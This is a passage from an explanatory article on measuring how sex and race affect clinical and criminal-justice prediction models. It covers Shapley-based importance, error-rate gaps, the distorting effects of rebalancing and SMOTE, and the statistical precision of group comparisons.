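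In *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, Grau, Nápoles and colleagues (2023) trained a random forest to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, using census data widely used in fairness research.

| Input | Average SHAP value | Association with sex (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status | 0.066 | 0.46 |
| Relationship | 0.055 | 0.65 |
| Occupation | 0.040 | 0.42 |
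| Sex | 0.014 | |

Sex ranked ninth of the 14 inputs, while the three inputs most closely associated with it were all among the top four. The relationship column has entries such as "husband" and "wife", which reveal the sex of many married people. Grau and colleagues rightly conclude that a low SHAP value doesn't rule out bias. Their own measure of hidden bias is less convincing because it spreads each input's importance to the inputs associated with it. Sex would therefore gain importance even if marital status and occupation predicted income equally well for women and men.

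### Crediting an attribute the model never receives

Some auditors want to know how sex or race is related to the predictions of a model that doesn't use it. Mase and colleagues designed cohort Shapley for this purpose. To explain one person's prediction, the method starts with the average prediction for everyone in the data. It then narrows the comparison to people who resemble that person in one variable, then in two, and so on, and records how the average changes at each step. As with other Shapley values, a variable's importance is the average of the changes it produces over all the orders in which the variables can be added.

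The method uses only real people, and the auditor needs only the predictions, not the model. But the auditor has to decide what counts as similar, for example which ages to group together. Comparing people on many variables can also leave very few in each group.

When the clinic records height, a sex-blind model gives a short woman with a middle test result a score of 22%. Cohort Shapley attributes −3.7 points of this score to height, −2.4 to sex and +3.4 to the test result. Sex has a negative attribution because women are mostly short and the model gives short patients lower scores. Cohort Shapley values don't show whether the model uses sex directly, because calculating them doesn't involve examining the model.

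Mase and colleagues applied cohort Shapley to 5,278 Black and White defendants from the COMPAS data. COMPAS doesn't use race, but race had a positive Shapley value for every Black defendant's prediction and a negative one for every White defendant's. They then applied the method to the prediction errors, scoring each missed case as 1, each false alarm as −1 and each correct prediction as 0. A negative average therefore means false alarms outnumber missed cases.

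| Defendants | Average contribution of race to the error | Average contribution of gender to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −3.6 points | +0.1 points |
| White | +5.4 points | −0.1 points |
| Women | +0.3 points | −8.2 points |
| Men | −0.1 points | +2.0 points |

The figures for gender fit the earlier evidence that women are rearrested less often than men with the same score. The contributions of race for Black and White defendants nearly cancel out when averaged over all women or all men, so an auditor who looked only at those averages would miss them.

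The errors come from ProPublica's records, which overstate rearrest, and Mase and colleagues say that the data are probably inadequate for judging COMPAS itself.

### Zero importance and unequal error rates

A blind model can't use the sex column, so the permutation importance and interventional Shapley value of sex are both zero, however large the gaps between women and men are. For example, when the clinic records height, its blind model finds 57% of female cases and 80% of male cases at the 25% threshold.

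Cohort Shapley would show that sex is related to those scores, but it can also give sex zero importance when the error rates differ. In the original clinic, the blind model's scores have the same distribution for women and men, so cohort Shapley gives sex a contribution of zero for every prediction. The model still underestimates men's risk by 6.25 points on average and overestimates women's by the same amount. The auditor can detect this with cohort Shapley only by including the outcomes. If the auditor explained the outcome minus the score, instead of the score, sex would get an average contribution of −6.25 points for women and +6.25 for men.

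Mougan Navarro gives a counterexample in which the predictions depend on the group. An input X is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the protected attribute is X squared, which divides people into group 1 and group 4. The score is 50% plus 10 percentage points for each unit of X, so people in group 1 score 40% or 60%, and people in group 4 score 30% or 70%.

Both groups have an average score of 50%, so revealing someone's group doesn't change their expected score when X is unknown. It doesn't change the score when X is known either, so the group's Shapley value is zero for everybody, in both the interventional and the observational version. But at a threshold of 65%, the model flags half of group 4 and nobody in group 1. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the same example to show that the protected attribute's Shapley values can't prove that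 a model's predictions are independent of the group.

This problem arises because the inputs depend on each other. Mougan Navarro proves that if a linear model's inputs are all independent, zero Shapley values for the attribute imply that predictions are independent of it. This result applies to predictions, not errors, a distinction the blind model in the original clinic illustrates.

Mougan Navarro proposes that an auditor train a second model to predict each person's group from the Shapley values of all the other inputs. If the second model does no better than chance, those inputs contribute to the scores in the same way for every group. For a model predicting income from American census data, the second model distinguished White people from people recorded as "Other" with an AUC of 0.74.

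The second model has to be flexible enough to fit contributions that differ between groups. In the counterexample, X contributes plus or minus 10 points in one group and plus or minus 20 in the other, and a linear model would miss that difference. The test also doesn't use the outcomes, so the clinic's blind model would pass it.

An importance of zero can be misleading for reasons other than dependence. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes models in which an input that matters for a prediction has an exact Shapley value of zero, while an irrelevant input has a nonzero value.

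### High importance and fair predictions

Sex has substantial importance in the clinic's aware model, which is calibrated for both women and men. If a missed case is as bad as three false alarms, the aware model's decisions are better than the blind model's for women and equally good for men. Requiring sex to have low importance would exclude the better model.

High importance for the errors, as in the COMPAS data, doesn't prove that the scores are unfair either. In the first section's example of two groups with calibrated scores of 20% or 60%, the model flagged 100 people in the first group, which had 80 cases, and 50 in the second, which had 60. False alarms therefore outnumbered missed cases in the first group but not in the second. Given each person's score and group, cohort Shapley would attribute −3.75 points of the error to being in the first group and +3.75 to being in the second.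 These figures are about as large as those for race in the COMPAS data, yet people with the same score have the same risk in both groups, so the difference comes from turning scores into decisions.

Some evidence suggests that importance can help detect unfairness. Cesaro and Cozman (2019), in *Measuring Unfairness through Game-Theoretic Interpretability*, trained three kinds of model on four data sets, with and without weights that made the outcome unrelated to the protected attribute in training. For each model, they compared the attribute's average SHAP value in the two groups. The difference tended to rise and fall with the gap in sensitivity between the groups. The overall size of the attribute's importance was a worse guide, since reweighting the COMPAS data increased the importance of race.

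The relationship Cesaro and Cozman found can't hold in general, because sensitivity depends on the threshold and Shapley values of the score don't. In the clinic, sex lowers women's scores by an average of 6.25 points and raises men's by the same amount, whatever the threshold. At the 25% threshold, the aware model's sensitivity is 54% for women and 84% for men. At 45%, it is still 54% for women but only 45% for men, so women now have the higher sensitivity.

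Auditors can avoid this by dividing the gap itself among the inputs. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) calculate how much each input contributes to a chosen rate, such as the acceptance rate or the false positive rate, separately for women and men. The difference between an input's two contributions is its share of the gap, and the shares add up to the whole gap. In most versions of the calculation on census income data, age and weekly working hours disadvantaged women, while marital status disadvantaged men.

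Amri-Jouidel and colleagues note that the signs matter for deciding what to change. If income raises both groups' acceptance rates but raises men's more, reducing its role narrows the gap by making both groups worse off. If an input raises men's rate and lowers women's, reducing its role makes women better off. But an exact breakdown doesn't show whether an input is a legitimate reason for the gap.

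### The effect of gender on the outcome

Mase and colleagues distinguish three ways a variable can be important. Changing it might change the outcome, removing it might make predictions less accurate, or changing it might change the prediction. Drop-column importance measures the loss of accuracy when a variable is removed. Permutation importance and Shapley values mainly concern how a model uses its inputs. None of the three methods measures the effect of gender on the outcome.

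Changing a patient's recorded sex from F to M, as in the earlier check with synthetic records, shows a causal effect of recorded sex on the score, but it does not change the patient's risk of disease.

Sex can have low importance in a model even when being a man or a woman has large consequences. In the earlier smoking example, sex adds nothing to the prediction once the model includes smoking, but the social pressures that lead more men to smoke would still partly explain their higher rate of disease.

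The contribution of sex to a score can also be large when women and men have the same true risk. In the earlier example of label bias, where doctors missed half of the cases among women with middle results, sex would still contribute −8.1 points to such a woman's score.

To estimate a causal effect, a researcher must say what would change. Some statisticians hold that the effect of something is undefined if no one could alter it, even in principle. Bollen and Pearl object that this rule would imply that the moon doesn't cause tides. In practice, researchers can ask about a more specific change. The effect of putting a woman's name on a loan application, for example, is different from the effect of a hormone on a disease, and researchers can't separate the two using only a column marked M or F. They need an experiment, or justified assumptions about what else differs between the people they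 compare.

### What each measure can answer

Two correct measures can rank the same variables differently. *Null importance* (2026) argues that this may happen because the methods suit different questions. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) likewise advises researchers to choose a method that fits their question. The table applies this to gender. None of its numbers supports the conclusion that gender has a causal effect on the outcome.

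| Measure | Question it answers | Conclusion it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-column importance | How much performance would a retrained model lose without gender? | If zero, that gender is unrelated to the outcome |
| Permutation importance | How much does the trained model's performance depend on correct entries in the gender column? | That a ban on gender would cost this much |
| Permutation among people with the same other inputs | How much does performance depend on what gender adds to the other inputs? | If low, that the model doesn't use proxies for gender |
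| Regression coefficient | How do predicted log-odds differ between women and men whose other inputs are the same? | If large, that gender changes many decisions |
| Interventional Shapley value | How far does the entry in the gender column move this person's score? | If zero, that women and men get similar scores or error rates |
| Observational Shapley value | How much does knowing this person's gender change their expected score? | If nonzero, that the model uses the gender column |
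| Cohort Shapley value of the prediction | How do predictions differ by gender among similar people in the data? | If zero, that error rates are equal |
| Cohort Shapley value of the error | Do the errors lean in a different direction for women and men? | If nonzero, that the scores are miscalibrated |

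## How sampling changes the error rates and the importance

The clinic example has equal numbers of women and men. If there were four women to each man, but each sex's risk at every test result were unchanged, the ideal aware model would stay the same. The blind model would change, and so would the apparent effect of adding sex and most measures of its importance. Developers can cause similar changes when they discard records, duplicate them or generate synthetic ones to balance the groups or the outcomes.

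### Four women to each man

In the equal sample, the blind score for a middle result is 30%, halfway between women's risk and men's. With four women to each man, it falls to 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%, below the clinic's 25% threshold. The scores for low and high results fall to 6% and 54%, so the blind model now flags only patients with high results.

| Sample | Group | Blind: sensitivity | Blind: specificity | Aware: sensitivity | Aware: specificity |
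|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | Women | 86.5% | 58.3% | 54.1% | 87.7% |
| Equal numbers | Men | 83.9% | 65.2% | 83.9% | 65.2% |
| Four women to each man | Women | 54.1% | 87.7% | 54.1% | 87.7% |
| Four women to each man | Men | 45.2% | 91.3% | 83.9% | 65.2% |

Adding sex removes flags from women with middle results in the equal sample, and gives flags to men with middle results in the other sample. In each case, the other sex's flags stay the same. The switch happens once women outnumber men by more than three to one. Two auditors studying the same disease with the same test and threshold could therefore disagree about which sex the attribute affects, and each be right about their own blind model.

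Most importance scores for sex change too. The next table assumes that the developer trains and tests the models on the same mix of patients.

| Importance of sex | Equal numbers | Four women to each man |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-column, accuracy at the 25% threshold | 9.0 points | −1.2 points |
| Drop-column, AUC | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| Drop-column, mean squared error | 0.0053 | 0.0034 |
| Permutation, accuracy at the 25% threshold | 3.0 points | 1.9 points |
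| Permutation, mean squared error | 0.0106 | 0.0068 |
| Average Shapley value, ignoring signs | 6.25 points | 4.0 points |

Drop-column importance for accuracy becomes negative because most of the men flagged only when the model includes sex don't have the disease. The Shapley figure of 4.0 is a weighted average of 2.5 points for women and 10 for men, so sex looks less important overall even though it matters more for each man. The risk gap between women and men with the same test result is identical in the two samples. Researchers comparing the role of sex across hospitals should therefore use risk gaps rather than importance scores.

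Suppose the clinic actually has four women to each man, and the developer duplicates men's records until the numbers are equal. The ideal aware model doesn't change, because it estimates risk separately for each sex. The blind score for a middle result rises from 24% to 30%, so sensitivity rises for both women and men, and specificity falls for both. The clinic could have made the same decisions with the original model by lowering its threshold from 25% to 24%. The rebalanced scores also average 24.75%, although only 21% of the clinic's patients have the disease.

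### Racial groups of equal size

In their study of hospital admissions, Licoppe and colleagues rebalanced the groups by randomly duplicating visits from the four smaller groups until each had as many visits as White patients. This reduced White patients' share of the training data from 58.5% to 20%. They then retrained the networks with and without race and measured the average change in score again.

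The averaging formula predicts the new figures fairly well, although the paper doesn't derive them from the old ones. Suppose the difference in risk between any two groups is a fixed number of points, whatever the other inputs are. Rebalancing then changes only the blind score, so the change from adding race should move by the same amount in every group. With groups of equal size, the five changes must also average zero. The original changes have an unweighted average of −1.7 points, so each should rise by about 1.7 points.

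| Patients | Original change from adding race | Predicted after rebalancing | Observed after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | +1.9 | +3.6 | +3.2 |
| Black | −3.1 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| Hispanic | −5.0 | −3.3 | −3.0 |
| Other | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Asian | −1.2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

All five predictions are within half a point of the observed figure. White patients' scores moved further because these patients were no longer the majority and no longer largely determined the blind score. Adding race had previously lowered Asian patients' scores but now raised them, although nothing about those patients had changed.

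Licoppe and colleagues conclude that race had no meaningful effect on predictions for the Asian and Other groups. But the small changes after rebalancing show only that these groups' risks are close to the average of the five groups. Their risks still differ from those of White and Hispanic patients whose other inputs are the same.

Duplication also adds no new patients. On average, each Hispanic patient's visit appeared 7 times in the rebalanced training data, and each Asian patient's visit 13 times. The researchers duplicated visits in the test data as well. A confidence interval that counted the copies as separate visits would be too narrow.

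### Changing the ratio of cases to non-cases

When the outcome is rare, a model can be highly accurate while missing every case, so developers often rebalance the classes. They discard some non-cases, duplicate cases, or use SMOTE, which creates new cases by interpolating between similar real ones.

Discarding non-cases inflates the scores. Among people whose true risk is p, a share p are cases and a share 1 − p are non-cases. If the developer keeps every case and a random share k of the non-cases, an ideal model trained on the remaining records returns:

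new score = p / (p + k × (1 − p))

This is the same as dividing the odds by k. If the clinic keeps a quarter of its non-cases, the odds become four times as high, and a 20% risk becomes a score of 50%. The clinic has to convert its threshold with the same formula, so 25% becomes 57.1%. With this new threshold, it makes the same decisions as before.

If the clinic leaves the threshold at 25% after class rebalancing, it flags everyone whose true risk is at least 7.7%. The aware model then flags every man, because the score for men with low results has risen from 10% to 31%. The blind model still does not flag patients with low results, because their score rises only from 7.5% to 24.5%. Adding sex now appears to raise men's sensitivity from 84% to 100% and lower their specificity from 65% to zero, with no effect on women. Before rebalancing, adding sex at the same threshold affected only women.

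An ideal model keeps everyone in the same order after class rebalancing, so its AUC doesn't change. Studies of fitted models have found roughly the same result, and also the loss of calibration that the formula predicts. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated logistic regressions on data rebalanced by duplicating cases, discarding non-cases or using SMOTE. All three methods led to strongly overestimated risks without improving the ranking, and changing the threshold instead had the same effect on sensitivity. *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* extended the simulations to other algorithms. Models trained on the original data were calibrated at least as well as those trained on rebalanced data, and standard recalibration didn't fully correct the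 rebalanced models.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) checked these results on ten medical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They retrained a range of models after making cases and non-cases equally common, then tested them on patients with the original mix. Compared with training on the original data, duplicating cases lowered the AUC by 0.002, discarding non-cases by 0.004 and SMOTE by 0.01. The mean squared error rose by between 0.029 and 0.080, far more than the 0.0053 improvement the clinic gets from adding sex. Rebalancing the classes can therefore harm the risk estimates more than the choice between an aware and a blind model.

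The formula can repair the scores if the developer did nothing except discard non-cases. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested two kinds of tree-based model on five data sets and found that the same correction fails for SMOTE. The cases SMOTE invents change which inputs are typical of a case, as well as how common cases are. The developer must then recalibrate the model using real outcomes. *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay* studied how to predict which stroke patients will reach the hospital late. In that study, a logistic regression had a mean squared error of 0.180 with SMOTE and 0.122 without it. Recalibration reduced the error with SMOTE to 0.123, but it used outcomes from the hospital where the researchers were testing the model.

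Class rebalancing also changes the mix of groups if their base rates differ. In the clinic, discarding three quarters of the non-cases raises men's share of the records from 50% to 55%, because more men than women are cases. Licoppe and colleagues had a similar concern, and chose not to balance their data by admission because doing so could introduce racial bias into the model.

### Balancing sex and disease together

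Pfohl and colleagues describe how an ideal aware model behaves when its training data are a selected part of the population. If selection depends only on the group, the model's risk estimates remain correct. If it depends only on the outcome, the scores are wrong, but people with the same score have the same risk in every group, so one correction works for everyone. If it depends on both, the same score can correspond to different risks in different groups.

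The third situation seems to have arisen in a study of liver disease. In *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, Straw and Wu (2022) used a public dataset of 583 Indian patients, of whom 142 were women and 416 had liver disease. They trained four kinds of model to predict the disease from blood tests, age and sex, and repeated the training and testing 100 times with different random splits. They then used SMOTE to add synthetic healthy patients until the two outcomes were equally common, and used it again to add synthetic female patients until there were as many women as men.

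| Data | Women with disease | Men with disease |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 of 142 (65%) | 324 of 441 (73%) |
| Outcomes balanced | 92 of 237 (39%) | 324 of 595 (54%) |
| Sexes also balanced | 187 of 595 (31%) | 324 of 595 (54%) |

Men's odds of disease were 1.5 times women's in the original data and 2.6 times women's in the final data. The balancing created most of this difference. The next table shows how the models performed, where "gap" means women's false negative rate minus men's.

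| Model | Gap, original | Gap, balanced | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 21.0 points | 12.9 points | 78.2% | 81.7% |
| Logistic regression | 24.1 points | 29.2 points | 71.3% | 74.5% |
| Support vector machine | 2.6 points | −4.6 points | 79.4% | 83.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 19.3 points | 19.8 points | 71.5% | 74.8% |

With the original data, all four models missed a larger share of cases among women and raised more false alarms among men, partly because they flagged the two sexes at different rates. In the logistic regression, for example, men's and women's false negative rates differed by 24 points but their AUCs by only 3. Balancing the data narrowed the gap for the random forest, widened it for logistic regression and reversed it for the support vector machine.

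The higher accuracy after balancing is weak evidence of a better model. Judging by the record counts, Straw and Wu seem to have balanced the whole data set before splitting it, so synthetic patients probably ended up in the test data. More than three quarters of the women in the balanced data were synthetic. Because SMOTE builds each synthetic patient from real ones, some test patients would have been blends of patients in the training data. The original accuracy figures are also less impressive because a model that diagnosed everyone with liver disease would have been right 71.4% of the time.

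Straw and Wu also used a procedure that kept the five most useful inputs. Gender was not among the five in the original data, but it was one of the top two after balancing. They suggest this may reflect biological differences between the sexes that only appeared once women were better represented. A simpler explanation is that balancing had made the disease much more common among men than among women, which would make sex a better predictor in those data whether or not it predicts the disease in real patients.

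None of their experiments removed gender while keeping everything else the same. Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024) made that comparison in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, training random forests on two public datasets of heart patients, with and without sex as an input, and with and without using SMOTE to equalize the numbers of women and men. The gap is again women's false negative rate minus men's.

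| Data | Training sample | Gap with sex | Gap without sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | Original | 7.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Heart failure | Balanced by sex | 17.8 points | 13.9 points |
| Coronary artery disease | Original | 11.7 points | 12.5 points |
| Coronary artery disease | Balanced by sex | −7.7 points | −10.5 points |

Removing sex changed the gap by 1 to 4 points. Balancing the sexes changed it by 10 to 23 points, in opposite directions in the two data sets. After balancing, the model missed 85% of women's deaths in the heart failure data, up from 36%, and 5% of women's cases in the coronary data, down from 25%. A developer therefore can't assume that balancing will help women, and a result from balanced data is weak evidence of what removing sex would do in the original data.

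Straw and colleagues note that synthetic patients add no new information and only change what a model emphasizes. The model may need more information about each patient rather than more patients. *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease* reports that training on each sex separately improved predictions for men, while those for women remained poor. It recommends adding risk factors specific to women, such as reproductive history.

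### Importance when cases are rare

The ratio of cases to non-cases also affects importance scores. If the clinic's records contained a tenth of the cases, about 3% of the patients would have the disease and no score from the aware model would exceed 19%. At a 25% threshold, neither model would flag anyone, so the importance of sex measured by accuracy would be zero. Its drop-column importance measured by AUC would still be 0.026, because AUC compares cases with non-cases and doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

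Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013), in *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests*, found a similar problem with the usual permutation importance, which counts the extra errors after shuffling a column. A random forest trained on data with very few cases classifies almost everyone as a non-case. Shuffling a useful column rarely changes these predictions, since the forest predicts a case only for an unusual combination of inputs. Shuffling can make the forest miss some cases it had found, but too few to affect the overall error rate much.

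The researchers simulated data with 15 useful variables and 50 useless ones, and checked how often each importance measure ranked a useful variable above a useless one. With 500 people, of whom 1% were cases, the usual measure did no better than chance, while a version based on the loss of AUC still separated them somewhat. With 1,000 people, both measures worked well when at least 10% were cases.

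They repeated the test on 2,613 real genetic records, adding a shuffled, and therefore useless, copy of each of the 43 variables. When the two outcomes were about equally common, both measures ranked every real variable above every copy. The AUC version's advantage was largest when the rarer outcome made up 5% to 15% of the data.

So if the outcome is rare and the software measures importance by accuracy, low permutation importance for sex is weak evidence that sex doesn't matter, especially in a small sample. The accuracy measure is still correct for a developer who wants to know how many more errors the forest would make if the values for sex were shuffled. Janitza and colleagues recommend the AUC version for ranking variables by how well they distinguish cases from non-cases.

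### Differences between the people in the test data

Gaps in error rates can also come from differences between the people in each group, which doctors call differences in case mix.

Pfohl and colleagues show how to adjust for this by weighting people differently in the test data. In the first section's two groups of 200 people, with calibrated scores of 20% or 60%, sensitivity was 75% in the group with 100 high scorers and 50% in the group with 50. If the auditor counts each high scorer in the first group as half a person and each low scorer as one and a half, both groups have the same mix of scores. The first group's sensitivity then falls to 50% and its specificity rises from 67% to 86%, matching the second group on both, so the whole gap came from the mix of scores.

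Matching the groups on the other inputs explains the whole gap if people with the same inputs have the same risk in every group. If risk also depends on the group, some of the gap generally remains, though matching on the ideal aware score removes it.

Adding the attribute can also create a gap in error rates that the blind model doesn't have. Suppose a disease affects 40% of men and 10% of women, and in both groups 80% of cases and 20% of non-cases test positive. With equal numbers of women and men, the blind model gives everyone who tests positive a score of 57%. At a 50% threshold it flags all of them, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 80% in each group. Adding sex lowers the score for women who test positive to 31% and raises it for men to 73%. The model then flags no women, so their sensitivity falls from 80% to zero, while men's stays the same.

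Pfohl and colleagues tried their weighting method on American census survey data. When they predicted who had public health insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved performance for nearly every group, and differences in the other inputs didn't generally explain the gaps between groups. When they predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, the improvement was smaller and the other inputs explained more of the gaps. A badly fitted blind model can also pass the test, because if it is equally bad for everyone with the same inputs, adjusting for those inputs makes its gaps disappear.

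### Matching patients before and after surgery

In *(Un)fairness in Post-operative Complication Prediction Models*, Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues (2020) tried several explanations for gaps between groups. They predicted death within 30 days and acute kidney injury for 52,499 surgical patients in St. Louis. Kidney injuries occurred in 4.8% of women and 7.8% of men. All five models missed a higher share of the injuries among women and raised fewer false alarms, while the positive predictive value was about the same for both sexes. Because the base rates differed, some difference in error rates was unavoidable, as with COMPAS.

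Training without sex or race hardly changed the gaps. Some other inputs, including gynecologic and prostate surgery and an "ideal body weight" calculated from sex and height, revealed a patient's sex. Reducing the number of White patients in the training data to match the number of Black patients didn't help consistently either. It lowered the false negative rate for Black patients but raised it for White patients, and several gaps grew.

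Tripathi and colleagues then changed the test data using propensity score matching. They trained a model to predict each patient's group from the other inputs, and paired patients from the two groups who had similar predictions. Among the matched patients, the models' average predicted risks for women and men were much closer together. The gaps in error rates also changed a great deal, but not in a consistent direction, and some reversed.

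The researchers matched nearly all Black patients, but 69% of women had no matching man, largely because many had operations that men rarely or never have. The matched results therefore apply to women who had the kinds of surgery that men also have. They can help explain a gap in error rates, but they don't show how often the model would miss a complication among all the women at the hospital.

A later study of delirium, a sudden state of confusion that can follow surgery, gives a clearer example of a reversal. In *Algorithmic bias in machine learning based delirium prediction*, Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues (2022) trained a random forest on 12,699 surgical patients. Removing the protected attributes didn't reduce the differences between groups. Matching changed the patients used to test the models but not the models themselves. Sensitivity was 6 points higher for Black patients than for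 White patients before matching and 10 points lower afterward.

Both figures can be right. A hospital that wants to know how many cases it will miss in each group should use all of its patients. The matched comparison is more relevant for a researcher who wants to know whether the model treats similar patients differently, provided that the matching accounts for the important differences between patients.

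### How precise a group's error rate is

Sensitivity is calculated from cases alone, so its precision depends on the number of cases in the group, not on the number of people. Suppose a model flags 40 of the 50 cases in a group. The estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a standard error of:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 5.7 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 69% to 91%. The Wilson method, which is more reliable with small samples, gives 67% to 89%. If 5% of the group have the outcome, the test data must include about 1,000 members of the group to contain 50 cases.

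The estimated difference in sensitivity between two groups is less certain than the estimate for either group. If each group has 50 cases and a sensitivity near 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 8 percentage points, so the estimated gap could be 15 points even when the true gap is zero.

An auditor who compares many small groups and reports the largest gap is especially likely to find a gap by chance. Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases*, tested a model that predicts strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. The gap in sensitivity was 2 points by race and 3 points by gender, but 9 points among the four combinations of race and gender. The test data contained 353 strokes, or about 88 per combination, few enough for chance alone to produce a 9-point gap. Souligne and Subbian estimated the gaps that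 random group membership would produce and found them about as large as the real ones.

### Comparing two models on the same people

To measure the effect of adding an attribute, an auditor should compare the two models' decisions person by person. Suppose the blind model flags 40 of a group's 50 cases and the aware model flags 34, so sensitivity falls by 12 percentage points. If the auditor treats the two figures as if they came from different people, the 95% interval for the change runs from −29 to +5 points, and the fall could be due to chance.

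But the two models give the same decision in most cases, and only the cases where their decisions differ contribute to the difference between the models.

| Changed decisions among 50 cases | Change in sensitivity | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 lose a flag, none gain one | −12 points | −21 to −3 |
| 12 lose a flag, 6 gain one | −12 points | −28 to +4 |

When all six changes go in the same direction, the evidence of a real fall is fairly good, because this would happen only 3% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. The evidence is much weaker when 18 decisions change and partly cancel out, even though the net change is the same. Readers can't distinguish these two situations using a published table that gives each model's sensitivity with a separate interval.

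For other measures, including importance, the auditor can recalculate the difference between the two models on many resampled copies of the test data. If some people appear more than once in the records, as in the emergency department data, the auditor should resample people rather than visits.

### Why repeated training is not enough

Results also vary from one training run to the next, especially if the developer splits a small data set differently each time. Straw and colleagues trained their heart failure model on 100 different random splits. It missed 36% of deaths among women on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points across the runs. The data contained only 34 women who died, so each test set had about 10 of them, and missing one more death raised the false negative rate by about 10 points. A developer who trained the model once with sex as an input and once without it could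 easily have found a large effect in either direction.

Averaging over 100 runs removes most of this noise, but all of the runs use the same 299 patients. Straw and colleagues found that women's false negative rate was 7.5 points higher than men's, with a p-value below 0.01 across the runs. This shows that the gap doesn't depend on one particular split of these patients, but not that it would appear in other patients. With 34 deaths among women and 62 among men, a rough 95% interval for the gap is 7.5 points plus or minus 20.

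The liver data support a firmer conclusion for three of the four models. The data include 92 women and 324 men with the disease, so the margin of error for the gap between the sexes is at most about 12 points. Those three models have gaps of 19 to 24 points, which are too large to explain by chance, but the support vector machine's gap of 2.6 points could be due to chance.

The delirium study's significance tests may have the same problem, because they probably treated 150 resampled versions of the data as separate evidence. In the study's intensive care data, adding protected attributes left the overall AUC at 0.87 but increased the largest difference between racial groups from 0.01 to 0.03. Tripathi and colleagues mark even differences of 0.01 as statistically significant. But the test data contained only 27 Hispanic patients with delirium, and an AUC of 0.87 based on so few cases has a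 standard error of about 0.045.

Licoppe and colleagues also used a single split of the data for their 50 training runs, so the variation between runs reflects only chance in training. This matters much less in their study because the sample was large. The test data included 7,113 visits by Black patients that ended in admission, which gives a margin of error for sensitivity of a little over 1 point, or somewhat more after accounting for repeat visits. The 10-point fall in sensitivity after they added race is far larger than that margin.
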